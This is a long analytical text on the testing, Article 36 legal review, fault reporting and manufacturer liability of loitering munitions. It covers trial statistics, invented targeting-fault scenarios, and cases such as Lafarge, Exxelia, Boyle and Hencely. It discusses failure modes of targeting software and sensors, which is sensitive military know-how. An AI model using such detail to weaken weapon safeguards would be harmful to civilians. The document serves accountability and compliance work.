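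The mine figures are much too lenient for a loitering munition, which could land in a street after an abort and endanger people within minutes. But a contract could use the same combination of a maximum failure rate, a deadline and a back-up. It might require that no more than one munition in 100 still has a live warhead ten minutes after coming down, and no more than one in 1,000 after a day. It could also allow time to convert munitions already in service, as both mine treaties did. The Protocol let states defer the requirements for existing mines for up to nine years.

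Proving a failure rate of one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence takes 2,995 trials without a failure. Testing the mechanisms separately takes far fewer trials. At the same level of confidence for each, 299 successful trials would support a failure rate of one in 100 for the first mechanism, and 29 would support a rate of one in ten for the back-up. Multiplying the two rates gives one in 1,000, but only if the mechanisms fail independently. A hard landing could break both at once, so some of the trials have to include a hard landing.

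## Testing the integrated weapon, legal review and changes after delivery

Testing two safety mechanisms separately would not reveal that a hard landing can break both at once. Integration, which joins sensors, software, munition, platform, communications and crew into one weapon, creates many more such faults. Each supplier tests its own part against its own specification, so someone still has to test whether the finished weapon hits the target the operator chose and whether the operator can stop it.

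### How sound parts can make an unlawful weapon

Suppose a manufacturer wants operators to notice approaching traffic, so it replaces the munition's 10-degree camera with a wider, 20-degree one. Both cameras produce pictures 640 pixels wide. The new camera passes all its tests, and the recognition software passed its tests years ago, on pictures in which every vehicle was at least 20 pixels long. A seven-metre tank reached that length at 1,280 metres with the old camera, but reaches it only at 635 metres with the new one, less than 13 seconds before impact at 50 metres a second. The software still labels vehicles farther away than that, but nobody has tested whether those labels are right.

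Connecting the munition to another firm's control software can cause faults even when each firm can show that its own clock is correct. GPS time runs 18 seconds ahead of UTC, the standard civil time. If the control station sets an approval's expiry in GPS time and the munition reads it as UTC, an approval meant to last 60 seconds lasts 78.

The two programs may also number vehicles differently, for example if the control software starts numbering afresh whenever it restarts. The operator might then approve an attack on "vehicle 7", meaning a tank, while the munition still has a lorry stored under that number. If the command includes the vehicle's position and picture as well as its number, the munition can refuse a command that does not match its own record.

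IHL prohibits a weapon outright if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. A munition that regularly confuses vehicle numbers would fall under that prohibition until someone corrected the fault. The camera problem is less serious in law because operators can ignore the labels until the munition is close enough, but only if somebody has found the problem and told them about it.

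A legal review of the munition alone could miss all three faults. Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026) reports that the Netherlands and Switzerland told the UN talks in 2017 that a targeting sensor installed as part of a missile system should be reviewed with that missile. Buchan would also review software that only advises people, if it helps them choose targets. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might leave out another firm's control software unless that software is an integral part of the weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* notes that states have to decide which military uses of AI to review. A manufacturer can help by naming the control software and version it used in its tests and stating that the results apply only to that version.

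### Who must review the weapon, and when

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty falls on the state, not the manufacturer. More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, but a 2019 article cited by Buchan reports evidence of reviews in fewer than 20 countries.

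States outside the Protocol may still have a narrower duty to review weapons. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel also reviews weapons without accepting that custom requires it. The ICRC derives a duty to review from Common Article 1, under which states must ensure respect for IHL. Buchan agrees, but argues that this duty only requires states to check a weapon against IHL before it enters service. Under Article 36, the review must start earlier and cover every rule of international law that binds the state, including human rights law.

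Each state decides who carries out the review. Lawand (2006), in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods*, written for the ICRC, found that Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden used committees, while Australia and the United States made a single official responsible. Reviewers need a thorough knowledge of IHL and access to engineers, doctors and other experts. Buchan thinks even a commander in the field could review a weapon with a legal adviser's help, but doubts they would have the technical knowledge to assess one that uses AI.

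A state that commissions a weapon should review the design, then the prototypes and test results, and complete its legal review before signing the production contract. A state that buys a finished weapon should complete the review before signing the purchase agreement. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that the traditional method is not sufficient for autonomous weapons, partly because reviewers have to be more involved in study and development. Early involvement also makes practical sense for a loitering munition, because a reviewer who sees the drawings can ask for a different camera, while one who first sees the finished munition may have to restrict its use or send it back for an expensive redesign.

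It is less clear when the duty begins if a company develops a munition with its own money. In Buchan's view, a state "studies" a weapon as soon as it examines the weapon to fulfil a legal duty, for instance when deciding on an export licence. On that reading, the exporting state would have to look at the munition's controls as well as its buyer. Until states accept that reading, a company should not assume that an export licence means a lawyer has assessed the weapon.

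### What the reviewer asks

The reviewer first checks whether a treaty or customary rule bans or restricts this type of weapon. If none does, the reviewer turns to the general rules, such as those against unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate weapons. American reviewers combine both steps by asking whether the weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. The reviewer assesses the weapon's normal or expected use.

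A legal reviewer can assess whether the weapon makes it harder for an operator to verify targets, limit civilian harm or cancel an attack. Most of the evidence for this assessment comes from the manufacturer. The reviewer cannot decide in advance whether a particular future attack will be proportionate.

| What the reviewer needs to know | What the manufacturer can supply | An answer that is too vague |
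|---|---|---|
| What the software will label as a target | The limits of the target profile, including the smallest images and the viewing angles tested | "Recognises main battle tanks" |
| How often it is wrong | Error rates by setting, such as night, snow or a busy street | "97 per cent accurate" |
| Whether soldiers understand the display | Interface trials, with every mistake the soldiers made | "Users rated it highly" |
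| Whether a person can stop the attack | Abort results for each mode, distance and quality of link | "Includes an abort function" |
| What has already gone wrong | Known failures, the software version and any correction | "No open safety issues" |

Lawand recommends that reviewers have the power to demand more information and tests from both companies and government departments. US Army rules from 1979 already required the developer to supply information and run experiments on request. A private company normally has this duty only if its contract or national law imposes it, so the ministry should include the duty in the contract before it needs the data.

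Test results are harder to interpret when nobody can explain them. Buchan warns that a neural network may separate combatants from civilians well in trials without its developers knowing why, so its success may be partly luck. The ICRC says a reviewer must be able to understand, predict and explain how an autonomous weapon works. An explanation matters most when an army wants to use the weapon in conditions the trials did not cover. If the software recognises tanks mainly by the tracks they leave in sand, it may fail on asphalt, and desert trials will not reveal this. A wrong label does less harm if the munition attacks only the vehicle an operator has picked, provided the operator really checks the label.

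A reviewer can approve the weapon, reject it, ask for changes or attach conditions. Buchan gives the example of an unmanned vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes civilians from combatants well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can turn those results into a checklist for commanders. Lawand says the state has to stop acquiring the weapon if it is unlawful in all circumstances.

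### Public procedures and the company's own review

Some states publish their review procedures. By 2006, Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States had given the ICRC the documents that set up theirs. France and the United Kingdom had said that they carried out reviews but had not handed over their instructions. SIPRI (2017) used a questionnaire to describe the procedures of nine states: the United States, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and six in continental Europe (Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland). Australia published a new guide in 2024.

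A company can learn from a published procedure what evidence to prepare, but not how strictly the state will judge it. An older SIPRI paper noted that there was no international body overseeing legal reviews and no established standards for conducting them. States usually keep their findings secret, although Lawand reported in 2006 that most American reviews were unclassified and open to public requests. Governments have begun to compare methods. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the third expert meeting on the subject, which Australia convened in Geneva in March 2025.

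A company may ask its own lawyers to review a munition, but their opinion can't replace the state's own review. The manufacturer has an interest in the sale, and it may not know how the buyer will use the weapon or what the buyer will connect to it. Lawand writes that a buyer "cannot simply rely on the vendor or manufacturer's position", nor on another state's review. The United Kingdom therefore reviews equipment even if another country's forces already use it.

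The company's review is still useful as evidence and as a way of finding problems early. Australian Defence Magazine's *Lawful by Design Industry Workshop* advertises an initiative that encourages companies to build IHL into research and development well before the formal review. Contractors must also involve the Australian Department of Defence's lawyers in decisions about new or materially modified weapons, but only if their contracts require it. A manufacturer should ask for this requirement if it is missing, because consulting the ministry's lawyers during design costs far less than having a munition rejected.

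### What a number of trials can prove

In this example, one trial is a complete attack, from the operator's choice of target to the hit or the abort. If the weapon fails in a share *p* of attacks, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually find the value of *p* at which that chance is 5 per cent, then say with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than that value.

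For 300 trials, this value is 0.99 per cent, so even a perfect record allows for a weapon that fails about once in 100 attacks. Dividing three by the number of trials gives almost the same answer. The formula also produces the earlier figure of about 3,000 trials for a failure rate of one in 1,000. Each failure makes the result weaker:

| Failures | Highest plausible failure rate after 300 trials | Trials needed to support a rate of 1% |
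|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

Even a good weapon, one that fails once in 1,000 attacks, has a 26 per cent chance of failing a test that requires 299 trials without a failure. The manufacturer may then ask for another attempt, but repeated attempts also make it easier for a less reliable weapon to pass. A weapon that fails in 1 per cent of attacks has a 5 per cent chance of passing on a single attempt, and a 23 per cent chance if the company can run the test five times and report the best result. The contract should fix the number of trials beforehand and require the company to report all of them. If the company corrects the software after a failure, it must restart the count for every function that the correction could affect.

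The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred attacks on the same parked tank in the same light mostly repeat one trial. If the company tests 270 attacks in open country and 30 in a mock town, all without a failure, the upper limit on the overall failure rate is 1 per cent, but the limit for the town trials alone is 9.5 per cent.

The company can run many of these trials without an explosion. It can test the link and the abort command on a munition with an inert warhead, which then lands, and it can test the camera by flying it past thousands of vehicles on an aircraft. Simulations can cover rare cases if the company checks them against real flights. The state should decide how low the failure rate must be, because it knows how often it expects to use the weapon. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, an army that makes 2,000 attacks should expect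 about 20 failures.

### Why results from a range may not apply to a city

A weapon's average error rate depends on where the company tested it. Suppose recognition software wrongly labels 0.5 per cent of civilian vehicles as tanks in open country and 6 per cent in a town, where walls and parked cars partly hide the vehicles. If nine out of ten civilian vehicles in the test are in open country, the average is about 1 per cent. An army that uses the same software mostly in towns, with the proportions reversed, will see about 5.5 per cent, far more than the average in the test report.

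Test ranges also differ from cities because targets often stand still, the weather has to be good enough to fly, and safety staff keep people away. The ICRC wants users of autonomous weapons to understand how the time of day, the weather and enemy countermeasures affect the sensors. It notes that ordinary munitions have a comparable problem when smoke disrupts laser guidance. An enemy can also alter objects deliberately, and Buchan gives the example of changing a school bus's appearance so that software mistakes it for a military transport vehicle.

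A manufacturer can't test every street, but it can choose trials that cover the main differences, such as traffic, partly hidden vehicles, reflections, heat from buildings and poor radio reception. The *Field manual multi-domain scenario catalogue* (2026) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, offers realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, with questions about IHL. The scenarios are about lethal autonomous weapons, but a test team could use the same settings for a munition that an operator guides. Where the company has no results, it should write "not tested" in its report instead of giving an average.

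### Testing crew and machine together

Testing the software and the operator separately can make the human check look much better than it is. For example, the software alone might label 20 of 400 pictures of civilian lorries as military vehicles, and operators working without it might mislabel 24. If these mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about roughly one picture. But operators who see the software's label first might accept 16 of its 20 mistakes, perhaps because the same shadows cause both to make mistakes or because operators trust the label.

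Only a joint trial can reveal this. It should use soldiers from the army that will operate the weapon, with the training they will normally receive, rather than the company's engineers, who know the display too well. Some trials should take place late in a shift, over a poor link, with several munitions in the air. The testers should record what the operators thought the weapon would do next, as well as whether it hit the target, because an attack can succeed even when the operator misunderstood the weapon's mode. The Patriot incidents showed how dangerous such a misunderstanding can be.

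The recent experiments with West Point cadets and simulated swarms can help a manufacturer design such trials, but the error rates from those experiments cannot replace the manufacturer's own.

### Manuals and training

A reviewer's conditions are useless if they stay in a classified file. Lawand says they should go into the weapon's operating procedures or the rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may use force. The non-binding UN draft of December 2025 also called for guidance, training and instructions for the people responsible for lethal autonomous weapons. The manufacturer usually writes the first version of a loitering munition's manual, so it decides how clearly the limits appear.

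A useful manual would replace "Performance may vary in complex environments" with specific warnings, such as "Ignore vehicle labels beyond 600 metres. At night in towns, the software wrongly labels about six civilian vehicles in 100." Better still, the display could hide labels beyond 600 metres, since few operators will remember the number under fire. The training course should include the failures the company found in its own tests, so that soldiers recognise them. If the company finds a new failure after the course, it needs to update the simulator as well as the manual.

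### When an update needs a new review

Software can change what a weapon attacks without changing its appearance. The ICRC says that states must carry out a new review when a modification alters a weapon's function or effects, including when machine learning changes how an autonomous weapon selects or engages targets. The GGE on LAWS draft would have required a review of changes with a "significant impact" on those functions. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, while Australia plans to extend its reviews of autonomous weapons throughout their service life.

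Buchan says that a drone made smaller and lighter to save fuel needs no new review. That is probably right for a reconnaissance drone. For a munition, lower weight could change how quickly it turns away after an abort command, so the manufacturer should at least repeat the abort trial before calling the change immaterial. If any update could change which objects the weapon labels or follows, when it attacks, or what the operator can see and stop, the company should send the test results to the reviewer and let the reviewer decide.

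Wartime leaves little time for legal review. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, two US Army officers describe a scenario from a symposium in May 2025. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, the weapon's sensors no longer recognise the tanks, and the army wants to update the software within hours. Under current US Army policy, if soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or effects, its legal opinion is no longer valid and a central office has to review the weapon again. The officers propose that unit lawyers carry out first reviews, or that headquarters approve a base system and let regional commands review later changes. They leave open when retraining the system on new enemy tactics requires a new review.

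Local reviews would be faster, but a unit lawyer can't judge retrained software from a description. The manufacturer could supply a fixed set of test pictures that the unit can run in an hour. Suppose the old software wrongly labelled five of 1,000 civilian vehicles and the new version, which recognises tanks with tyres, wrongly labels 25. The update solves the army's problem but makes mistakes about civilian vehicles five times as common. The lawyer can then approve it for an area without civilian traffic and send it back if the unit plans to use it in towns. The test set needs to include lorries loaded with tyres. The company should keep the pictures out of the training data, or the software may learn the answers.

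If weapons keep learning during use, each munition may become a different weapon from the one the reviewer approved. Lundgren and Wood think such systems almost certainly cannot go through the testing that armed forces need before fielding them. It is safer to collect data in the field, retrain the software elsewhere, and install the new version only after testing it.

### Fault reports, records and investigations

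Lawand recommends a new review when new evidence about a weapon's performance appears, even after the purchase. The manufacturer will often have that evidence first, because it hears from several customers. If one army reports that the picture freezes in severe cold, the company should warn every other army that uses the same camera. It can leave out that army's name and location and still state the temperature, the software version, what the operator saw and what to do until a correction arrives. It should send the warning even if it doesn't yet know the cause, because operators can already avoid cold-weather attacks.

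Article 36 does not oblige companies to warn the army about faults, so the contract should. It could require a warning within 24 hours if a fault might cause an attack on the wrong target or stop an abort command from working, and a monthly report on less serious faults. The army also has to report faults to the company, or the company will learn only about those it finds itself.

Records let a manufacturer trace a fault to the weapons that might have it. The company should keep every released version of the software, the data and settings used to train it, the test results, and a list of which munitions carried each version. Australia keeps a register of its legal reviews, and the United States keeps permanent files. A manufacturer has equally good reason to keep its records for as long as any customer uses the weapon, and for some years afterwards, because an investigation may begin long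 after an attack.

After a suspected unlawful or mistaken attack, the first task is to stop routine data deletion and copy the logs. Reinstalling the control station's software may erase the only record of what the operator saw. The manufacturer's engineers will probably have to help investigators read the data. But the company has an interest in the result, so the investigators should keep an untouched copy and have someone independent repeat the analysis.

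### When the customer changes the weapon

Armies increasingly retrain software, replace radios or connect new controllers themselves. The state remains responsible for the legal review, whoever makes the change. Who does the other tasks depends on the contract, and the division in the table is a proposal.

| Change | Who tests it | What the manufacturer should still do |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer updates the software | The manufacturer, on the complete weapon | Describe every changed function and supply the results to the reviewer |
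| The army retrains the software with its own pictures | The army | Supply test pictures and old results, and warn that the old error rates no longer apply |
| Soldiers connect another firm's controller | The army, with both firms' help | State which combinations it has tested and explain what each command means |
| The army activates a dormant search mode | The army and the manufacturer | Disclose the mode before the sale and supply its test results, since the weapon becomes autonomous |

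A manufacturer can reasonably argue that it is no longer responsible for a function the customer has changed, if it explained the risks and did not help with the change. That argument does not cover the functions the customer left unchanged. If an army retrains only the recognition software, for example, the company should still report a fault in the abort radio.

The company can also make software changes visible. At start-up, the munition can calculate a short code from its software and compare it with the code of the reviewed version. If they differ, the display can show "changed since legal review". The operator and commander will then know that the old test results may not apply, though the army may have good reasons to fly the munition anyway.

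### A file for one invented munition

An army wants to buy a loitering munition with the 20-degree camera described above and connect it to another firm's control software. The munition locks on to a vehicle an operator has picked and has no search mode. The file below lists each duty, the manufacturer's evidence, what is missing and what the army's reviewer decides.

| Duty and its status | Evidence | Gap | Decision |
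|---|---|---|---|
| Determine whether use would be unlawful (the state; binding under Article 36) | A description and test of every mode | The company used only its own control software | Order trials with the army's control software |
| End each approval after 60 seconds (the company; contract) | The munition's timer passed its own test | In the new trials, approvals lasted 78 seconds | No delivery until the firms correct the clocks and repeat the trials |
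| Attack only the chosen vehicle (the company; contract) | 300 attacks without a wrong target, 30 of them in a mock town | The failure rate in towns could be as high as 9.5% | Approve for open country; require about 270 more successful trials before use in towns |
| Label vehicles correctly (the company; contract) | The software passed with the old camera | No results for vehicles smaller than 20 pixels | Hide the labels beyond 600 metres |
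| Let the operator stop an attack in time (the company; contract, in support of the army's duty to cancel) | In daylight, 57 of 60 soldiers responded within nine seconds | Up to 12% of soldiers might be slower; no trials at night | Approve for daytime only; add slower responses to the training |
| Report known faults (the company; contract) | A list of 14 faults, 13 of them corrected | The picture freezes below −15°C and nobody knows why | Prohibit use below −10°C and warn every customer |

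Once the clocks are synchronized, the army may use the munition against vehicles in open country, by day and above −10°C. The approval names one version each of the munition's software and the control software, and the manufacturer has to tell the reviewer before changing either.

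## Who answers when a duty is breached

After a bad strike, investigators can also use a manufacturer's test reports and fault list to establish what the company knew. In another invented case, a contract requires a munition's abort command to work until three seconds before impact. In March the manufacturer's testers send 400 abort commands in flight. Six have no effect, because the munition's software discards any command that arrives while the tracker is refreshing its picture. A manager postpones the fix to the next release and leaves the failures out of the monthly report to the army. In November an operator sends one of these munitions at a tank, sees a bus come into view, and presses abort seven seconds before impact. The command has no effect, and nine passengers die.

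The operator tried to cancel the attack, and the commander had no reason to doubt the abort command. The manager broke the company's contract with the army, but the passengers' families cannot enforce that contract and would have to rely on criminal law or bring their own civil claim.

### Whether there is a war crime to assist

Employees of a manufacturer seldom take part in an attack, so the most likely charge against them is aiding and abetting, which means helping someone else commit a crime. This charge normally requires that the other person did commit a crime. In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for SIPRI, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) explain that people who develop or use such weapons could be criminally responsible if they intend to attack protected people or know that the weapon will cause civilian harm out of proportion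 to the military advantage.

Neither describes the attack on the tank. The operator wanted to spare the passengers, and the commander expected the abort command to work. Even a careless commander might not have committed a war crime, because Bo and colleagues point out that neglecting the duty to take precautions is not in itself a crime under international law.

Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is enough for a war crime. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires intent and knowledge, and most commentators think this excludes recklessness. The difference matters for the manager. If the abort command fails 1.5 per cent of the time, an army that uses it 200 times has a 95 per cent chance of at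 least one failure. From the test results, the manager could expect a failure sooner or later, but did not know that one would happen with a bus in the way.

Different facts would make a charge of assisting a war crime more plausible:

| Facts | Could the manager have assisted a war crime? |
|---|---|
| The case as described | Probably not, because nobody committed one |
| The army deliberately attacks buses, and the manager knows this and keeps delivering munitions | Yes, if knowledge is enough |
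| The manager disables the abort command to help the army attack buses | Yes, even if the law requires a criminal purpose |

In the second row, the manager would be just as guilty if the abort command worked. Aiding and abetting therefore applies to sales to criminals much more than to faulty design. Manslaughter under national law fits the hidden fault better, because it usually requires only serious negligence. But prosecutors would need jurisdiction over deaths abroad and proof that a corrected munition would have missed the bus.

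### Purpose or knowledge

Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute covers anyone who assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, including by providing the means. A manufacturer that only wants to make money arguably has no such purpose, even if it knows what its customer is doing. In a 2016 case about bribed witnesses, an ICC trial chamber held that knowledge alone was not enough.

Customary law, as the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Sierra Leone applied it, requires only that the helper knows about the crime and contributes substantially to it. Courts have convicted suppliers without requiring proof that they wanted anyone to die. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm supplied the poison gas Zyklon B, and his deputy, because they knew the SS was using it to kill people. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted Frans van Anraat, a businessman who sold Iraq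 a raw material for mustard gas.

A purpose test would exempt almost everyone who sells weapons for profit, including those who know exactly how the buyer will use the next shipment. Its supporters argue that armies that commit crimes usually also fight lawfully, so a knowledge test might make every supplier a criminal. The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals chamber had a similar concern in 2013, when it acquitted General Momčilo Perišić because his aid to Bosnian Serb forces was not "specifically directed" at their crimes. Less than a year later, the appeals chamber, with different judges, rejected the "specific direction" requirement. Under a knowledge test, the requirement of a substantial contribution already protects many suppliers with only a remote connection to a crime.

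French law also relies on knowledge. According to *Lafarge trial*, an article on a case against a cement company, a French court set a lower threshold than the Rome Statute's, and its decision makes it possible to prosecute companies that sell arms to forces committing international crimes. The Malabo Protocol, an African treaty not yet in force, would allow an international court to try companies. Verfassungsblog (2026) notes that the treaty defines both corporate intention and corporate knowledge but does not specify which complicity requires.

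### Design before the war

Even a knowledge test is hard to apply to designers, because they may have finished the munition years before it kills civilians in a war, and before anyone had planned a crime. Bo and colleagues consider it unclear when the acts of developers, or of people involved in buying a weapon, would amount to participation in a war crime.

The company's later actions are easier to connect to a crime. Suppose it delivers 500 munitions in 2024 and its customer goes to war in 2026. In June, a UN inquiry reports that the customer is using them against ambulances. In August, the company ships another 200, along with an update that helps the tracker follow vehicles. A prosecutor can infer little from the 2024 delivery, but after the UN report the company can hardly deny knowing how its customer might use the new munitions. Spare parts, training and repairs raise the same problem,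 so a manufacturer should reconsider each of them when credible reports of crimes appear.

### Courts that can try a company

The ICC can try only individuals. Companies can face criminal trials in some national courts, including those of France, the Netherlands and the United States. Germany does not try companies for crimes, but the authorities can prosecute managers and fine the firm.

The court also needs a link to the case. French courts have jurisdiction if a suspect or a victim is French (Ayad, 2026, *Comment les militants propalestiniens et des ONG ont investi le terrain judiciaire*). If the munition's manufacturer is French, the families could file a complaint in Paris even though the passengers died outside France.

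*Lafarge trial* counts at least thirteen criminal proceedings against companies in France by 2025. The most advanced concerns Lafarge, which kept a cement factory running in Syria during the civil war until Islamic State seized it in September 2014. The Tribunal de Paris (2026) tried the company alongside eight other defendants. Völkerrechtsblog's *Criminal Law of Mass Crimes* reports that the court convicted all nine of financing terrorism and that the former chief executive went to prison. A separate investigation into complicity in crimes against humanity continues.

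Financing terrorism is easier to prove than a war crime. The Lieber Institute's *From Nuremberg to Lafarge* explains that American prosecutors, who obtained a guilty plea from Lafarge in 2022, did not have to prove an armed conflict or a link between it and the company's conduct. Opinio Juris' *Profiting from Atrocity* (2025) raises terrorist financing and sanctions evasion as alternative charges against companies that make explosives or bomb components. But these charges depend on who the customer is, so they would not help the passengers' families if the company lawfully sold the munition to a state's army.

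### The Exxelia inquiry

A French investigation into a component maker shows how difficult such a case is. On 17 July 2014 an Israeli missile hit the roof of the Shuheibar family's home in Gaza City, killing three children aged eight to ten who were feeding pigeons there. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Palestinian family sues French technology company for complicity in war crimes* reports that the family found a part marked "Eurofarad France" in the debris. Experts identified it as a Hall effect sensor made by the French company Exxelia Technologies. Such sensors detect magnetic fields and can measure the position of moving parts.

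The family first complained to the French authorities in June 2016, alleging manslaughter and complicity in a war crime, according to *Complaint lodged against French company Exxelia Technologies* (2016) by Al Mezan, a Palestinian human rights organisation that supports the family. In 2017 the family filed a second complaint as a civil party, a procedure that can bring a case before an investigating judge. The judge heard five family members in Paris in July 2023, according to Al Mezan's *Nine years after Israeli missile attack on the Shuheibar family home* (2023). Al Mezan also sent a witness. Ayad's January 2026 survey of French cases mentions the complaint but no trial or verdict.

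The family's lawyer, Joseph Breham, told DW's *Made in France* (2021) that an accomplice is someone who "knowingly assisted or facilitated" a crime. To convict Exxelia, a court would first have to find that the attack was a war crime. The family says there was no military target in the house, but evidence of what the attackers knew and intended is mostly in Israel. Ayad reports that the Israeli government spent €400,000 on law firms over ten years, partly to deal with this case. The court would then have to decide what Exxelia knew. The complaint alleges that Exxelia knew its sensor would go into a missile that might be used to commit a war crime, which is a weaker claim than saying it knew a particular army was misusing the missile.

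Exxelia, unlike the manager in the invented case, is not accused of hiding a fault. The sensor may have worked as it should. A sensor that fails could even spare a target, so the quality of the part doesn't show whether the company is guilty.

In June 2025 the French Human Rights League filed a similar complaint against another French company, Eurolinks, and the Israeli firm IMI Systems over parts that link machine-gun bullets. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *French NGO sues arms producer Eurolinks seeking truth on alleged components delivery* says the complaint alleges complicity in war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide since October 2023. If Eurolinks delivered the parts during the war, its knowledge would be easier to prove than Exxelia's.

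### The American government contractor defence

A civil claim does not require a war crime. The families could argue that the manufacturer was negligent or that the munition was defective. If the manufacturer is American and sold the munition to the US Army, it would probably rely on the government contractor defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988).

The case concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash during training. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inwards. The contract, however, required it to open outwards. As the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) explains, state law cannot make a company pay for a design that the federal government chose, if the company meets three conditions:

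| Condition | In the invented case |
|---|---|
| The government approved precise specifications | It specified a working abort command, but did not approve software that discards commands |
| The equipment conformed to them | It did not, because the command failed in six trials |
| The supplier warned the government of dangers it knew about | The manager left the failures out of the report |

The manufacturer has to meet all three conditions, so its defence should fail. The third condition exists because a company might otherwise protect itself by keeping quiet about a danger. If the manager had reported the six failures and the army had formally changed the specification to accept the munitions anyway, the company would have had a much better defence. The families might then have had no claim against anyone, since the US government is immune from many claims over military decisions.

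Under the False Claims Act, the government can also recover three times its own loss from a company that knowingly bills it for goods that do not meet the contract, but that money does not go to the families.

### Koohi and the makers of Aegis

In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed all claims by relatives of those killed on Iran Air flight 655 against the US government and the makers of Aegis. Under American law, the government is immune from claims arising out of combat in time of war, and the court held that this immunity applies even when war has not been declared.

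That immunity covers the government but not its contractors, so the court needed another reason to dismiss the claims against the companies. It reasoned that armed forces owe no duty of reasonable care to people they direct force against in an authorised operation. If the relatives could sue over the design of Aegis, the manufacturers would owe a duty that the law was meant to exclude. The court therefore did not have to decide whether Aegis was defective.

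This protection is much wider than *Boyle*'s because it does not depend on what the government specified or what the company disclosed. The bus passengers' families could lose their case even if they had the manager's test report.

### What Hencely changed

Other appeals courts extended the idea to companies that provide services in war zones. Fluor was one such company, working at Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan. In 2016 a Taliban operative employed by Fluor's subcontractor blew himself up there, killing five people and injuring Winston Hencely, a soldier who had tried to question him. The Army found that Fluor had not supervised the man properly and had let him check out tools he did not need for his job, which he used to build the bomb. A federal appeals court nevertheless dismissed Hencely's claim because it arose from combat activities under military command.

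The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the question for the Supreme Court as whether to extend *Boyle* to a contractor that had broken its contract and violated military orders. On 22 April 2026 the court refused, by six votes to three. A contractor has a defence if the government told it to do what the claimant complains about, but not merely because the harm happened in a war. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the contractor, Fluor, had to pay.

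For manufacturers, the opinion's example from *Boyle* may matter more than the Bagram facts. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, state law can still require a safety feature, because the manufacturer can meet both requirements. Similarly, if the Army requires an abort command but leaves the software to the company, a claim about that software does not challenge a military decision.

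The judgment weakens *Koohi* but does not expressly overrule it. A manufacturer could argue that Fluor's victim was an American soldier on his own base, whereas the passengers died in an attack on an enemy tank. The families could reply that although the Army decided to attack the tank, the manager decided to leave the fault in place. Their reply fits the U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning better, because the court asked whether the conduct was the military's own. For Aegis, the answer might depend on who chose what the large screens displayed. If the Navy chose it, *Boyle* could still protect the manufacturer.

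Justice Samuel Alito objected that trials of this kind would expose military secrets and let juries judge military policy. In Hencely's case, Fluor planned to blame the Army for giving the bomber access to the base, which could require questioning commanders and demanding sensitive documents. The munition's manufacturer might likewise argue that nobody should have attacked a tank beside a road. It would then ask for the video, the orders and the Army's reasons for attacking at that moment.

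This objection has practical force, but the government can still protect itself under the majority's rule. The government can claim that evidence is a state secret, and a judge may dismiss a case that cannot proceed fairly without it. Congress can also grant immunity by statute, as it has for contractors in the atomic weapons testing programme. The families may need little evidence about the operation to prove the main fact in their case, that the company's own tests revealed the fault.

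### Weapons under European product liability law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still cover earlier products. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent. Relatives can claim for a death if national law gives them that right.

The new directive expressly includes software and has no exemption for weapons, so a munition sold to an EU member state's army appears to fall within it, as does the munition's targeting software. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. Member states must implement the directive in national law, and a government might try to exclude weapons by relying on the EU treaties' exception for essential security interests in the arms trade.

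Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A warhead is not defective because it explodes when it hits a tank, but a weapon that ignores some abort commands probably is, since those commands are meant to prevent unwanted harm. Courts can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. This could help the families obtain the March test results.

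There is no direct equivalent of the *Boyle* defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if the defect results from complying with a legal requirement, but a ministry's contract specification probably does not count as one. The manufacturer could argue that a ministry specification for a weapon is as compulsory in practice as a regulation, though the specification binds the manufacturer only if it accepts the contract.

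The directive has two large gaps for weapons. First, a European company that exports munitions directly to an army outside the EU may never have placed them on the EU market. Second, claims normally expire ten years after a product reaches the market, but munitions can stay in storage longer. A substantial modification can restart the period, so a major software update in year nine might keep the manufacturer liable until year nineteen. Even for a munition sold to an EU army, a court would first have to decide which country's law applies to a death on a foreign battlefield.

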